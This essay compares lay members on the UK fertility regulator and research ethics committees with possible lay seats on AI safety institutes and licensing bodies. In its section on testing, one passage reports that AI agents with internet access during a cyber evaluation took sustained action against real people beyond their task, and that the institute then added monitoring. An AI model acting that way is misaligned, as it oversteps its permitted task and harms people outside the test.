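# Lay members on bioethics and technology regulators as a model for AI safety institutes and licensing bodies

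## What are lay members, and why consider them for AI bodies?

A lay member is a member of an official body who comes from outside the profession, science or industry that the body oversees. Lay members read the same papers and take part in the same decisions as professional members, who belong or once belonged to that field. The arrangement is common in medicine and research. *Lay members and animal technologists* (Jennings, 2010) cites lay input on the British committees that review medical research on patients and on the environment department's scientific advisory committees. Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI systems, and some people want other bodies to license those systems. Whether lay members belong there too depends on what lay members do and what kind of decisions the AI bodies make.

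### A journalist and an embryo licence

On 14 January 2016, four members of the Licence Committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) met in London to decide whether a laboratory could edit the genes of human embryos. The HFEA regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in the UK, and no embryo research project can operate there without its licence.

One of the four was Kate Brian, a journalist and author. BioNews, a news service on fertility and genetics, reported her appointment to the HFEA as a lay member. At the time she edited the *Journal of Fertility Counselling* and was the London organiser of a patient charity. The other three were Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, who was the chair; Lee Rayfield, a bishop, who was the deputy chair; and Anita Bharucha.

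The applicant, Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute, wanted to use CRISPR/Cas9, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to learn what certain genes do in the first days of human development. According to the minutes of the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), two expert reviewers raised doubts. One could not at first support the research, partly because Niakan might not find enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage. The other suggested using RNA interference instead, which turns down a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. The committee concluded that a shortage of embryos might make the research difficult but was no reason to refuse a licence, and it judged CRISPR the more promising method.

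Members then had to apply the legal test, which allows the HFEA to license embryo research only if the work is "necessary or desirable" for a purpose listed in statute, such as increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, and only if it is necessary to use human embryos. They accepted that mouse embryos would not do, because at the same stage these lack the gene products Niakan wanted to study. They renewed the licence for three years, on condition that the new work not start until a research ethics committee approved it. BioNews reported in *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos* that Niakan's team stood to be the first outside China to edit the genes of human embryos. Critics quoted in The Independent saw the decision as the start of a slippery slope.

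So a journalist helped to decide a contested question in developmental biology, and some of the decision was plainly technical. The minutes attribute every opinion to "the committee" and give no count of votes, so readers can't tell what she contributed or whether four embryologists would have decided otherwise.

A lay member of the HFEA could also be a scientist from outside fertility medicine. The HFEA (2016) counted eight lay and four professional members at its meeting that May, and five lay and four professional members in July, when Greenfield and two others were absent. The three absentees must all have been lay, including Greenfield, a geneticist who worked outside fertility medicine. Other bodies define "lay" differently.

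Lay seats were planned for this regulator from the start. In 1984 the government told Parliament that Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment had recommended a new statutory body to license embryo research, with "substantial lay representation" (Hansard, 1984).

A lay member applies for a post, serves for years and handles case after case. At the HFEA the post pays £7,883 a year for three days a month, according to the 2026 recruitment pack, the same as when Brian joined in 2014. Other ways of involving outsiders work differently. In a public consultation, officials gather people's views and then make the decision without them. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme, commissioned a public dialogue of this kind on the rule that embryo research must stop at 14 days. The holder of a stakeholder seat speaks for an organised interest. The HFEA has separate groups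 for patient organisations and for professionals, and its *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026) record their meetings. A panel drawn by lot, such as a citizens' assembly, brings together randomly selected people to consider one question and then disbands.

### Five jobs

Supporters of lay seats say that lay members do five jobs. A member could do one well and another not at all, so each claim needs its own evidence.

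Professionals may be lenient towards their own profession, and lay members can guard against that. One young person interviewed for *Young people's views about the purpose and composition of research ethics committees* reasoned that scientists have a vested interest in whether research goes ahead, and wanted some members with no stake either way. A lay commissioner quoted in the Judicial Appointments Commission's *The importance of lay voices in judicial appointments* made a milder point, that choosing judges could become insular if left to lawyers. Voting records would be good evidence of professional bias if they showed lay and professional members splitting on matters that affect the profession's income or reputation. Comparing similar cases before bodies with many lay members and bodies with few would also be good evidence, but the effect of lay members may be hard to isolate because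 governments may add them after a scandal and tighten other rules at the same time.

A second job of lay members is to speak for the people whom the decisions affect. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes treatment guidelines for England. Its *What lay members do* defines a lay member as someone with personal experience of using health or care services, who passes on what patients and carers think. A clearer name for such a person is a lived-experience member. The ideal person for this job has a large stake in the outcome, so the job conflicts with guarding the public from vested interests, which ideally falls to someone with no stake. *Whose voices?* also describes a "Catch-22", taken from earlier research, in which people must be ordinary to represent their community, but ordinary people lack the skills to represent it effectively on a committee.

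To show that lay members speak for those affected, a researcher would want evidence that they raise concerns the professionals missed, that patients asked separately share those concerns, and that the concerns influence the decision. The ethnographic study *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* shows why attendance lists are poor evidence. Researchers observed meetings about a guideline for very ill babies, where most lay members were relatives who cared for such children. The health professionals often spoke of their duty of care and asked each other questions, but they rarely asked the lay members what they thought.

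Another argument for lay members is that ordinary people's values should count when a decision involves value judgements. Training in embryology, for example, doesn't equip anyone to say how much an embryo matters. Westmore (2026), in *People like you review health and social care research studies*, gives the examples of whether a study is fair and whether participants would understand what taking part involves. The University of Wolverhampton's *Lay Membership of Ethics Committees* makes the same argument but cautions that no individual can be expected to represent the whole range of public opinion.

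Lay members' values may not be those of ordinary people. *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), a recruitment pack, calls for a strong record at a senior level from lay and professional applicants alike. Graham James, who now chairs the Licence Committee, was Bishop of Norwich for 20 years, according to the HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*. A fair test would give lay and professional members the same file, with the facts agreed, to see whether they weigh it differently and whether the lay members' answer is closer to what the wider public thinks. If the two groups agree, perhaps because doctors are citizens too, lay members may be adding little on that kind of case.

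The fourth job requires a willingness to ask questions, but no special values. Experts can leave assumptions unspoken among themselves, but have to spell them out for a magistrate or a teacher. Another lay commissioner at the Judicial Appointments Commission reports that useful reflection often starts with "outsider" questions. Evidence of this would be a transcript or an observer's notes showing that, after a lay member asked a question, someone stated an assumption, admitted an uncertainty or changed the text. A member could do this job for years without ever changing the result of a vote. But the questions can also become a ritual. *Un espace d'engagement citoyen*, which followed non-expert members of scientific advisory committees, asked whether the new seats opened up expert advice or merely reinforced it. It concluded that the seats could change things only if committees valued lay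 membership as a way to examine critically how they produce advice.

The last reason is legitimacy, the hope that people will more readily accept a decision if some of those who made it resemble them. Westmore argues that research needs volunteers, that volunteers need to trust it, and that ordinary people on ethics committees help to build that trust. He is chief executive of the Health Research Authority, which runs these committees, and he doesn't measure the effect. Researchers could do so with surveys or experiments that tell only some participants who sat on a committee, then ask all of them how much they trust its decision.

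In *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?*, a study of Canadian drug assessment committees, technical members doubted that two lay people per committee could represent a broad range of interests. One still considered the lay members legitimate because they had experienced illness themselves or with a loved one.

Lay members can also add legitimacy without doing any of their other four jobs. A member who sits silent through every meeting might still raise public trust, and the public would then be trusting a safeguard that does not work. So a finding that lay seats increase confidence is weak support for having them unless other evidence shows that the members contribute. Much of the case for lay members comes from the bodies that appoint them and from people who have served. Their testimony is a fair guide to what the seats are for, but participants can seldom know how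 a decision would have gone without lay members.

### Testing, licensing and setting standards

Public bodies can oversee AI in three different ways. They can test a system and report what they find. They can license it, so that nobody may develop or release it without permission. Or they can set standards in advance that every system or developer has to meet.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, tests AI models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model, made by the US company Anthropic, did better than earlier ones at hacking puzzles and much better at simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic did not need the institute's permission to release it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power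 to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new systems.

Measuring a model's hacking ability is mostly work for specialists, but the institute also has to decide which tests are worth their dangers. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, well beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reworked the tests' design, and by 1 October it was ready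 to resume most of them. Engineers can estimate the chance of a repeat, but they also need someone to judge how much risk strangers should bear, without having agreed to it, for knowledge that may protect everyone. Research ethics committees regularly deal with the medical equivalent of this question.

A licensing decision ends in yes or no, as the gene-editing decision did. For AI, the decision would be whether a company may release a particular model. The United States came close to such a system in July 2026, when Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described a nearly finished scheme for evaluating models before release. It was nominally voluntary, though Hess reported doubts about whether it truly was. A related proposal would require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. Lorica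 (2026), who is wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria for this and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Deciding that requires estimating the danger, which expertise in machine learning helps greatly with, and judging how much danger is acceptable.

A standard sets down that view before anyone considers a particular model. Suppose a committee has to fix how many times in a thousand attempts a model may give usable help with a weapon before it fails. A lower limit lets less danger through but keeps more useful systems off the market. Testers later apply the number as though it were purely technical. The HFEA sets standards as well as licensing clinics, because the law requires it to maintain a Code of Practice that every licensed clinic must observe. The UK's AI institute published technical guidance in October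 2026 on gaps in how developers evaluate models, summarised in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Guidance of this kind is advice, and a regulator could not hold a company to it as it could to a standard.

The sociologists Collins and Evans ask, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, whether technical decisions that affect the public should rest on the widest democratic process or on the best expert advice. They warn that the democratic route risks paralysis and that relying on experts invites popular opposition. Lay seats are a compromise between the two, and they make sense only where a decision includes something a non-expert can judge. The case for lay members on AI bodies therefore depends on which decisions in testing, licensing and standard-setting involve judgements that technical expertise alone cannot settle.

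Elected politicians could also make such judgements, so the need for them does not by itself justify appointing a lay member. Parliament had already made many of these judgements for embryo research by the time Brian and her colleagues met. It had set the 14-day limit, listed the acceptable purposes and banned placing an edited embryo in a woman. The committee had only to apply those choices to one laboratory. Members of an AI body without a comparable statute would have to make more of the moral choices themselves.

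## Who counts as lay, and who chooses them?

A law that creates a lay seat has to define who counts as an outsider, and someone then has to choose the member. Official bodies use at least four definitions. A former IVF patient is an ideal lay member under one and may be ineligible under another.

### Four definitions

The HFEA defines "lay" by exclusion. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, bars past and present registered doctors from being its chair or deputy chair. It also bars anyone who has ever been "concerned with keeping or using" eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or who has helped to commission or fund research of that kind. These people fill the professional seats, which are a minority of the board, and everyone else counts as lay. So a retired dermatologist who has never handled an embryo is a professional, while Greenfield, the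 geneticist who chaired the gene-editing decision, was a lay member.

Research ethics committees review studies on people before they begin. Since 28 April 2026, UK committees that review drug trials have had a legal definition of a lay member. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a lay member has no formal qualification related to clinical research or healthcare and no professional experience in either. The Health Research Authority interprets this broadly, and its examples of lay people include hospital managers, auditors, vets, people with science degrees and healthcare assistants. Healthcare assistants don't easily fit the definition, since many of them wash, feed and monitor patients as part of their job.

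Americans call these committees institutional review boards, and federal rules set two requirements for their lay members. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), each board needs at least one member whose main concerns are non-scientific and at least one who has no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. A physicist from across town could meet only the second requirement, and the hospital's own lawyer only the first. The National Institutes of Health has ruled that one person can meet both, but Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, thinks regulators should reconsider that ruling.

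US agencies have also disagreed about who is a non-scientist. HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, which an advisory committee sent to the US health secretary in 2011, compares two sets of guidance. The Food and Drug Administration wanted people with little or no scientific or medical training, which ruled out nurses and pharmacists. The Office for Human Research Protections considered whether someone's background would incline them to see research as a scientist does. The committee wanted a flexible joint rule that would let a board seat a long-serving primary school teacher with old training in psychology as a non-scientist, if it could justify the choice.

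NICE counts people with experience of health or care services as lay, along with unpaid carers, advocates and people who work with a relevant charity. It bars health and care professionals from lay seats only if they work in the committee's topic area, so a stroke nurse with severe eczema could apparently be a lay member of a committee on eczema.

The table shows how these rules apply to five people, assuming that the US board belongs to a hospital, the NICE committee is writing guidance on fertility treatment, and the former patient runs a shop. "Unclear" means that the wording of the rules does not settle the case.

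| | HFEA | UK research ethics committee | US board: non-scientist | US board: unaffiliated | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired GP | No | No | No | Yes, but unclear if the GP once worked for the hospital | Unclear: the bar is on professionals who work in the topic area, in the present tense |
| Academic bioethicist | Yes, unless they helped decide on funding for embryo research | Yes in official guidance; unclear in the regulations if their degree is in medical ethics | Yes | Only if they work elsewhere | Only with experience as a patient, carer or advocate |
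| Hospital administrator | Yes, but unclear if they ran a fertility clinic | Unclear: yes in official guidance, but they have worked in healthcare | Unclear: depends on their training | Not at their own hospital | Only with experience as a patient, carer or advocate |
| Former IVF patient | Unclear: they may have been "concerned with" using embryos | Yes | Yes | Unclear if this hospital treated them | Yes |
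| Commercial lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they do no work for the hospital | Only with experience as a patient, carer or advocate |

Former patients are the hardest case. In ordinary English, someone whose embryos a clinic created and froze was concerned with using embryos. Parliament probably meant the people who do the work, but *Chair of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), a recruitment pack, adds to the doubt by paraphrasing the law as a ban on anyone with "current or past involvement with treatment". A former patient who read that could reasonably conclude that she shouldn't apply.

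The retired GP could make the opposite mistake. The pack for ordinary members describes a professional in the present tense, as someone who must "be a registered medical practitioner". A GP who has left the register might therefore think a lay post was open to them, although the statute's definition also covers former doctors.

A commercial lawyer easily qualifies as lay everywhere except at NICE, which gives no weight to legal training. The HFEA's rule excludes people with a professional stake in fertility treatment, while NICE seeks people with a personal stake in the care it writes about. Anyone defining a lay seat must first decide whether it matters more to keep out professional interests or to bring in personal ones.

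### How people get the seats

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA after an open competition. *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* sets out the steps for the two seats advertised in 2026, one lay and one professional. Ministers choose a panel to assess the candidates. Ministers can see the full list of applicants and comment before the panel picks a shortlist, and can comment again before the interviews. The panel then reports which candidates are good enough to appoint. A minister chooses whom to appoint, or appoints nobody and reruns the competition.

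The 2026 panel consisted of a senior official from the health department, the HFEA's chair and a former board member of the Human Tissue Authority, another regulator. Panellists with these backgrounds know what the job needs, but they may favour candidates who resemble the members they already work with.

An independent commissioner checks that ministers follow the published code for appointments. The Commissioner for Public Appointments' *Annual Report 2024|25* (2025) records 449 new appointments by UK ministers that year across all the bodies it covers, 51 appointments without competition, 11 complaints and 5 breaches of the rules. The number of complaints may understate the problems, because rejected candidates rarely know how the minister reached the decision. The government also helps choose the commissioner. *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister announces new candidate* names Fiona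 Cannon as the Prime Minister's preferred candidate for the post.

Open competition is slow. According to the *Public Appointments Data Report 2024/25* (2025), departments took an average of 212 days from the closing date to a candidate's acceptance, against a target of three months. The 2024 general election, which froze sensitive appointments, may explain some of the delay. The science department, which houses the AI Security Institute, also averaged 212 days and missed the target in all four of its competitions.

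In the United States, the hospital or university whose research is under review assembles its own board, and the federal rules do not cover how it should find outsiders. Between 2007 and 2009, Klitzman interviewed 46 people from boards at 34 institutions, nearly all of them chairs, administrators or regular members. Boards often seemed to find their "community members" by word of mouth. One was a retired director of research. Another had been the board's own administrator, and stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a company whose studies the board reviewed. She was not a scientist and no longer worked for the institution, so she could arguably pass both federal tests. A separate rule would bar her from reviews in which she had a conflicting interest, which might include much of what her employer submitted.

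UK ethics committees avoid the most obvious form of this problem because, under the 2025 regulations, a national authority appoints their members rather than the researchers' own hospital.

### Terms, removal and pay

An HFEA member serves for up to three years at a time. Ministers decide whether to reappoint members, and only exceptionally let them serve more than two terms or ten years in total. Christine Watson was reappointed for another three years from May 2026, according to *Appointments made April 2025 to March 2026*.

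Removing a member mid-term is harder. *Schedule 1 The Authority* lets the health secretary dismiss a member who misses meetings for six months without permission, or who is unable or unfit to do the job. The health secretary can suspend a member while investigating either ground, for up to six months at first. Certain bankruptcies and prison sentences end membership automatically. An unpopular vote is not grounds for dismissal, but a health secretary who disliked one could wait for the member's term to end and appoint someone else. Reappointment is therefore a weak point in a lay member's independence. A single longer term would remove the temptation to please the health secretary, but a poorly chosen member would stay longer.

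The HFEA pays lay and professional members the same, £7,883 a year, or about £219 a day. The member who chairs the audit committee gets £13,137. The authority's chair, who must be lay, gets £47,360 for two to three days a week. NICE pays its lay members a fee for each meeting they attend. Klitzman found that some US boards paid only their community members, often to make them feel less marginal. The payment may well do that, but it also means the institution is paying people who are supposed to have no ties to it.

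### Who gets appointed

Official figures on the people UK ministers appoint to regulated posts count lay and professional appointees together. At 31 March 2025, 13 per cent of those who gave their ethnicity were from an ethnic minority, compared with 17 per cent of the economically active population. Among the health department's appointees, the share was 16 per cent. Of all appointees, 4 per cent declared a disability, compared with 18 per cent of the economically active population.

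The *Public Appointments Data Report 2024/25* has no figures for appointees' ages or occupations, but it does cover their parents' jobs. Of those who answered, 67 per cent grew up in a household where the main earner had a professional job, and 27 per cent came from a working-class background. In the health department's bodies, the working-class share was 21 per cent. These figures are unreliable because only 18 per cent of appointees answered the questions about social background, and about half gave their ethnicity. Justice ministry posts, such as prison monitors, also make up more than half of the total.

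There is less evidence on lay members' occupations, and it is older. Hapeshi's (2015) thesis on UK research ethics committees describes legal, academic and computing expertise as typical of the people then classed as lay. Klitzman cites an earlier survey of 32 unaffiliated and non-scientist members of US boards, of whom 71.9 per cent had advanced degrees. They had served for 8.4 years on average, long enough to absorb much of the professionals' outlook.

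### Whose side are they on?

A person can meet every legal test for a lay seat and still side with the profession. Christine Hogg and Charlotte Williamson made this argument about British health committees in *Whose interests do lay people represent?* (2001). Their observations led them to think that some lay members tend to support professionals or managers, even where patients would see their own interests differently, although people generally assume that lay members work for patients.

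They sorted lay members into three categories. Supporters of dominant interests back the professionals, whose view of healthcare already prevails. Supporters of challenging interests back the managers, who want to change how professionals work. Supporters of repressed interests back patients, whose concerns the system tends to overlook. If a committee were deciding whether patients must consent before students watch their appointments, a supporter of dominant interests might worry about the students' training, and a supporter of challenging interests might worry about appointments running late. A supporter of repressed interests would ask whether a patient who has already undressed can really say no.

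Hogg and Williamson wanted appointing bodies to take these alignments into account. That is harder than checking a CV, because none of the four definitions covers a candidate's sympathies, and an interview panel of officials and regulators may overlook deference to professionals or mistake it for good judgement.

Their case rests on their own observations, so it can't show how many lay members fall into each category. Lay members who agree with doctors aren't necessarily serving them, because sometimes the doctors are right. To tell the difference, a researcher would need decisions where the interests of patients and professionals clearly diverged, and separate evidence of what patients wanted.

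Other work does make the pattern plausible. *Whose voices?* describes lay people becoming "quasi-professionals" as they acquire the skills health officials expect of them, though it adds that these skills can also help them contribute more. One chair spoke approvingly to Klitzman about clergy on the board who praised studies from the pulpit and helped recruit volunteers. Klitzman notes that the rules did not intend this and that it can create conflicts of interest. These clergy had become part of the research effort even though they were outsiders by training and employment.

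### Representation or independence?

Critics of lay seats often complain that lay members are not typical of the public. *Lay perspectives*, an article in the BMJ, lists this among the common objections to involving lay people in research. The figures on appointees and the HFEA's requirement of a senior career lend some support to this objection.

No small group could be strictly typical. If a board drew eight lay members at random from a workforce that was 17 per cent ethnic minority, there would be more than a one in five chance that it had no minority member. People who belong to a group may also know little about it. Klitzman reports that one US board brought in an American Indian representative to help it review research, then discovered that this person knew little about the culture. The stronger form of the complaint is that a requirement for senior experience skews every board in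 the same direction, whereas random gaps would even out across many boards.

Defenders of lay seats can reply that lay members are there to be independent and need not be typical of the public, just as an auditor need not be typical of the shareholders. The HFEA's statute fits this view well. The minister must consider whether the views of both men and women inform the authority's work, but the other rules on lay members concern who is too close to the field. Any member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally leave the decision to others. If the member takes part anyway, the decision is void.

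The reply works less well elsewhere. It fails at NICE, because a lay member with no experience of the services would be no use to the committee. The federal rule that gives US boards an unaffiliated seat also calls for diverse members who are sensitive to community attitudes. Most of the people Klitzman interviewed thought the outside members should ideally represent research subjects, but they often couldn't agree on which ones.

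The HFEA's recruiters value diversity as well as independence. They tell applicants in their pack that boards work best when they "reflect the diversity of views of the society they serve". A body that defends an unrepresentative board as independent can't also cite its members as evidence that the public's values were represented. It needs other evidence of what the public thinks, or a different way of choosing members.

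Lay members who are independent of a profession can still depend on the government for their appointment. This may matter little for embryo research, since ministers have little financial stake in which laboratory gets a licence. It matters more for AI, because a government seeking investment from AI companies would be choosing the people meant to be independent of those companies, and deciding whether to reappoint them.

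## How do the lay majority and lay chair work at the UK fertility regulator?

The HFEA has had a lay chair and a lay majority since it began work in 1991. The law requires lay members to outnumber professionals on the full board, but not on the smaller committees that make most of the hard decisions or at board meetings that few members attend.

### From Warnock to the 1990 Act

The government set up Mary Warnock's inquiry in July 1982, with doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian among its members. According to Hansard, the inquiry found IVF, egg and embryo donation, and embryo research ethically acceptable under strict controls. It recommended that one independent body license the research and license and inspect every NHS and private clinic offering specialist treatment. The Warnock Report also recommended that the body have a lay chair, which the minister left out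 of his summary to Parliament.

Its case for outsiders rested on public confidence. *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose*, from the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that publishes news and comment on fertility and genetics, quotes the main passage. The new body's membership had to be "wide-ranging" if the public was to believe that it was independent and free of undue influence from "sectional interests". Clinics that sell treatment have such an interest, and so do scientists who need embryos for their work. A board made up of these people might decide every case fairly, but the public would have trouble knowing that.

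A board can have members from many backgrounds without having a lay majority, so Parliament still had to decide how many members would be lay when it passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the HFEA, the regulator created by the Act, has survived several proposals to abolish it or merge it with other regulators.

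### The arithmetic

*Schedule 1 The Authority* requires the chair and deputy chair to be lay, as the Act defines the word. Among the other members, professionals must make up at least a third but fewer than half. The board must also have at least one doctor and at least one person who has kept or used eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body. These rules also prevent a minister who distrusts scientists from filling the board with lay people.

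A board of eleven has nine members besides the chair and deputy. A third of nine is three and half is four and a half, so three or four of them can be professionals. The other five or six are lay, which makes seven or eight lay members including the chair and deputy.

The same calculation works for a board of any size. If there are *n* members besides the chair and deputy, and *p* of them are professionals, then *p* must be at least *n*/3 and less than *n*/2. The chair and deputy must be lay, so there are *n* + 2 − *p* lay members, which is *n* + 2 − 2*p* more than the number of professionals. Since 2*p* is less than *n*, that margin is always at least three. Without the chair and deputy, it could be as small as one.

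The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 21 January 2026* (2026) record that all fourteen members attended, nine of them lay and five professional. With twelve members besides the chair and deputy, the Act allows four or five professionals, so the board had the maximum. Absences change the balance from one meeting to the next. The HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) for 19 November record seven lay members and five professionals, and its *Authority minutes* (2026) for March record nine and four. At the July 2016 meeting, lay members outnumbered professionals by one.

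The minutes give totals without saying who belongs in which group, but the biographies on the HFEA website make it fairly easy to work out. Five members have plainly professional backgrounds:

- Tim Child and Geeta Nargund, both fertility doctors
- Frances Flinter, a clinical geneticist
- Stephen Troup, an embryologist
- Alison McTavish, a nurse who managed the Aberdeen Fertility Centre

If they are the five professionals, every other member is lay. The lay members would include Christine Watson, a retired Cambridge professor of cell biology, and Zeynep Gurtin, a sociologist who has studied fertility treatment for two decades and has had IVF herself. They would also include Anya Sizer, who has two children from IVF, spent seven years overseeing patient care at the London Women's Clinic and still freelances there.

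The HFEA apparently treats former patients as lay, although the Act's wording leaves room for doubt. Someone who earns money from a clinic the HFEA regulates also seems to count as lay. Sizer declares her work in the sector at board meetings, and the conflict-of-interest rules would normally keep her out of a decision on that clinic's licence. But the Act's definition of a lay member does not exclude everyone with a tie to the fertility business.

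The other lay members are a lawyer, a former BBC film-maker who is now a magistrate, a bishop, a professor of medical law, a public health official and an adviser on health data. Nearly all of the nine could follow a technical paper. Critics once worried that the lay members had too little expertise. According to Hansard (1992), Lord Kennet asked why an authority of 21 people included an actress and a Bank of England official but no lay moral philosopher. The minister replied that the government had thought carefully about the mix of skills. Rosamund Scott, the law professor on today's board, is also a philosopher.

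### Who decides what

Most licensing decisions never reach the full board. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), in force since 1 June, divide the work between the board, its committees and a panel of staff.

| Body | Main decisions | Who votes | Smallest valid meeting | If the vote is tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Authority | Policy, the Code of Practice, budgets | All members | One third of members | The person chairing has a casting vote |
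| Executive Licensing Panel | Routine clinic licences and renewals; simple imports and exports | Three HFEA staff | Three | Cannot happen, because nobody may abstain |
| Licence Committee | New research licences, serious incidents, suspensions | Up to seven members | Three | The application fails |
| Statutory Approvals Committee | New conditions for embryo testing; mitochondrial donation | Up to five Authority members, from a pool of ten | Three | The committee chair has a casting vote |
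| Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee | Advice on science; which laboratory processes to authorise | Three to six Authority members | Three | The committee chair has a casting vote |

When a clinic wants to renew its licence, an inspector's report normally goes to the Executive Licensing Panel, whose members the chief executive picks from the staff. No lay or professional member of the Authority takes part. If officials are unsure whether a case belongs with the panel or the Licence Committee, they must presume under the standing orders that it belongs with the panel. The panel must refer a case to the committee if it wants to revoke or change a licence against the holder's wishes.

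The staff panel has the larger caseload. The papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) on 1 July list 19 items that the panel handled at three meetings between 12 May and 9 June, and six that the Licence Committee handled at its one meeting. The board has also been giving the panel more work. In May 2026, board members voted unanimously to let staff decide straightforward applications to import or export eggs, sperm and embryos. This is a sensible use of people who work three days a month, but it means that lay members vote on only a minority of licensing decisions, mostly the difficult ones.

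A new embryo research project goes to the Licence Committee. A lawyer must attend every meeting, and the committee chair can invite a scientific or clinical adviser, but neither can vote. Members may reject an adviser's advice, but they must then record their reasons and send them to the applicant, who will probably understand the science better than the committee does.

Under today's rule on ties, two members could block a project by voting against it at a meeting of four, like the one that allowed gene editing in 2016.

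The Statutory Approvals Committee decides whether a genetic condition is serious enough for clinics to test embryos for it. It also rules on tissue typing, which means testing embryos to find a tissue match for a seriously ill sibling. The standing orders let the staff panel approve some of these cases if the condition is already on the list. The committee must also approve each patient who wants mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on faults in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

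Members considering an embryo-testing application read the clinic's evidence, an independent expert's review and a report from the Genetic Alliance, which represents patients. So a lay member doesn't have to supply the patients' view from personal experience. Applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026, which added to members' workload.

The committee's chair, Flinter, spent 25 years in a hospital team that tested embryos. The Act requires a lay chair only for the Authority, so a professional can chair this committee and hold its casting vote. The Licence Committee does have a lay chair, Graham James.

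Scientific advice comes from a committee on which up to eleven outside experts sit without a vote, alongside three to six Authority members who can vote. At least one of those members must have clinical or scientific expertise, but none has to be lay. The HFEA's *SCAAC minutes* (2026) record that the committee was reminded in February that its role is advisory. The only decisions it makes itself are about which processes clinics may use.

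The membership rules for these committees reserve no seats for lay people. The chair of the HFEA appoints the members, so the balance between lay and professional members on each committee depends largely on her. She also approves the board's agendas, appraises its members, decides whether to fight legal cases and makes the final decision on what the standing orders mean. A professional chair could give fellow professionals most of the seats on the Licence Committee without breaking the Act's rule on the make-up of the board, so having a lay chair may matter more in practice than the size of the lay majority.

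### When professionals outnumber lay members

The full board has only a weak rule for meetings at which lay members are in the minority. A quorum is a third of the members, or five people on a board of fourteen. The January 2026 board had five professionals, so in theory they could have held a valid meeting without any lay members.

Under the HFEA standing orders, if professionals form the majority of a quorum, the chair can block a vote or let it go ahead, and nobody can overrule her. The deputy has the same power when the chair is away. If both are absent, the members present choose someone to run the meeting. That person could be a professional, and the standing orders don't make clear whether they could block a vote.

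Decisions by email have no such check. A written resolution passes if at least a third of the members reply and most of those who reply agree. On a board of fourteen, it could pass with five replies, three of them in favour. Every member receives the email and has at least three days to answer, so lay members would be left out only if they did not reply.

A board meeting without lay members is very unlikely, and none of the recent meetings came close to that. A committee meeting of three people, two of them professionals, is much more plausible. It would be valid under the ordinary rules, and the chair would not have to consider whether it should go ahead.

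The board can also rewrite these protections if it has notice of the change, two thirds of its members are present and at least half of those present are in favour. Only Parliament can alter the proportions in the Act.

### What members decided about embryo testing

A May 2026 decision shows in unusual detail how the board handled a question involving science, law and values. Eight lay members and four professionals were present.

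The Act bans testing embryos except for listed purposes. One is to look for any of the more than 2,000 serious genetic conditions that the Statutory Approvals Committee has so far approved. When Parliament passed the law, a test checked for one condition. Modern sequencing can check for many at once, so testing a couple's embryos for one disease they risk passing on could also reveal dozens of others. The board had to decide whether the clinic could look at those results and use them to choose an embryo.

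Staff offered the option of forbidding it. Members thought this was too restrictive and against patients' interests, and preferred to let clinics look for some other approved conditions. They thought this fitted the wording of the Act, but worried about where to set the limit. One member argued that clinics should not look for a condition unless the parents were known to carry a faulty gene. The head of policy, a member of staff, pointed out that nobody could give informed consent to a test for all 2,000 conditions, because each would need its own explanation and counselling.

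The board accepted the permissive option in principle, provided it saw the guidance first. It also required clinics to record why they were testing for each additional condition. Members suggested that staff ask the National Screening Committee to help choose the conditions.

People want lay members for judgements like these, which concern how much parents should know about an embryo and when useful information becomes a search for defects. The minutes don't show whether the lay members took a side, or which side they took. Under the standing orders, minutes should not usually name who made a comment or show how anyone voted, although members can ask for their own vote to be recorded.

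In the last stage, the whole board would receive the final draft for comments on "substance not style", and then Flinter, Child and Scott would sign it off. Two of them are professionals and, if the count above is right, the third is a lay member. The mostly lay board had set the direction but left open which extra conditions clinics could look for, the issue that troubled members most. The final wording would therefore be approved by a mostly professional group.

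On another question, the law left the members almost nothing to decide, and it would have bound a board with no lay members in the same way. Some companies offer to rank embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes to estimate the risk of a disease. The board noted that this is unlawful in the UK because such a score does not identify a particular abnormality in a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion. It agreed to publish a clear statement.

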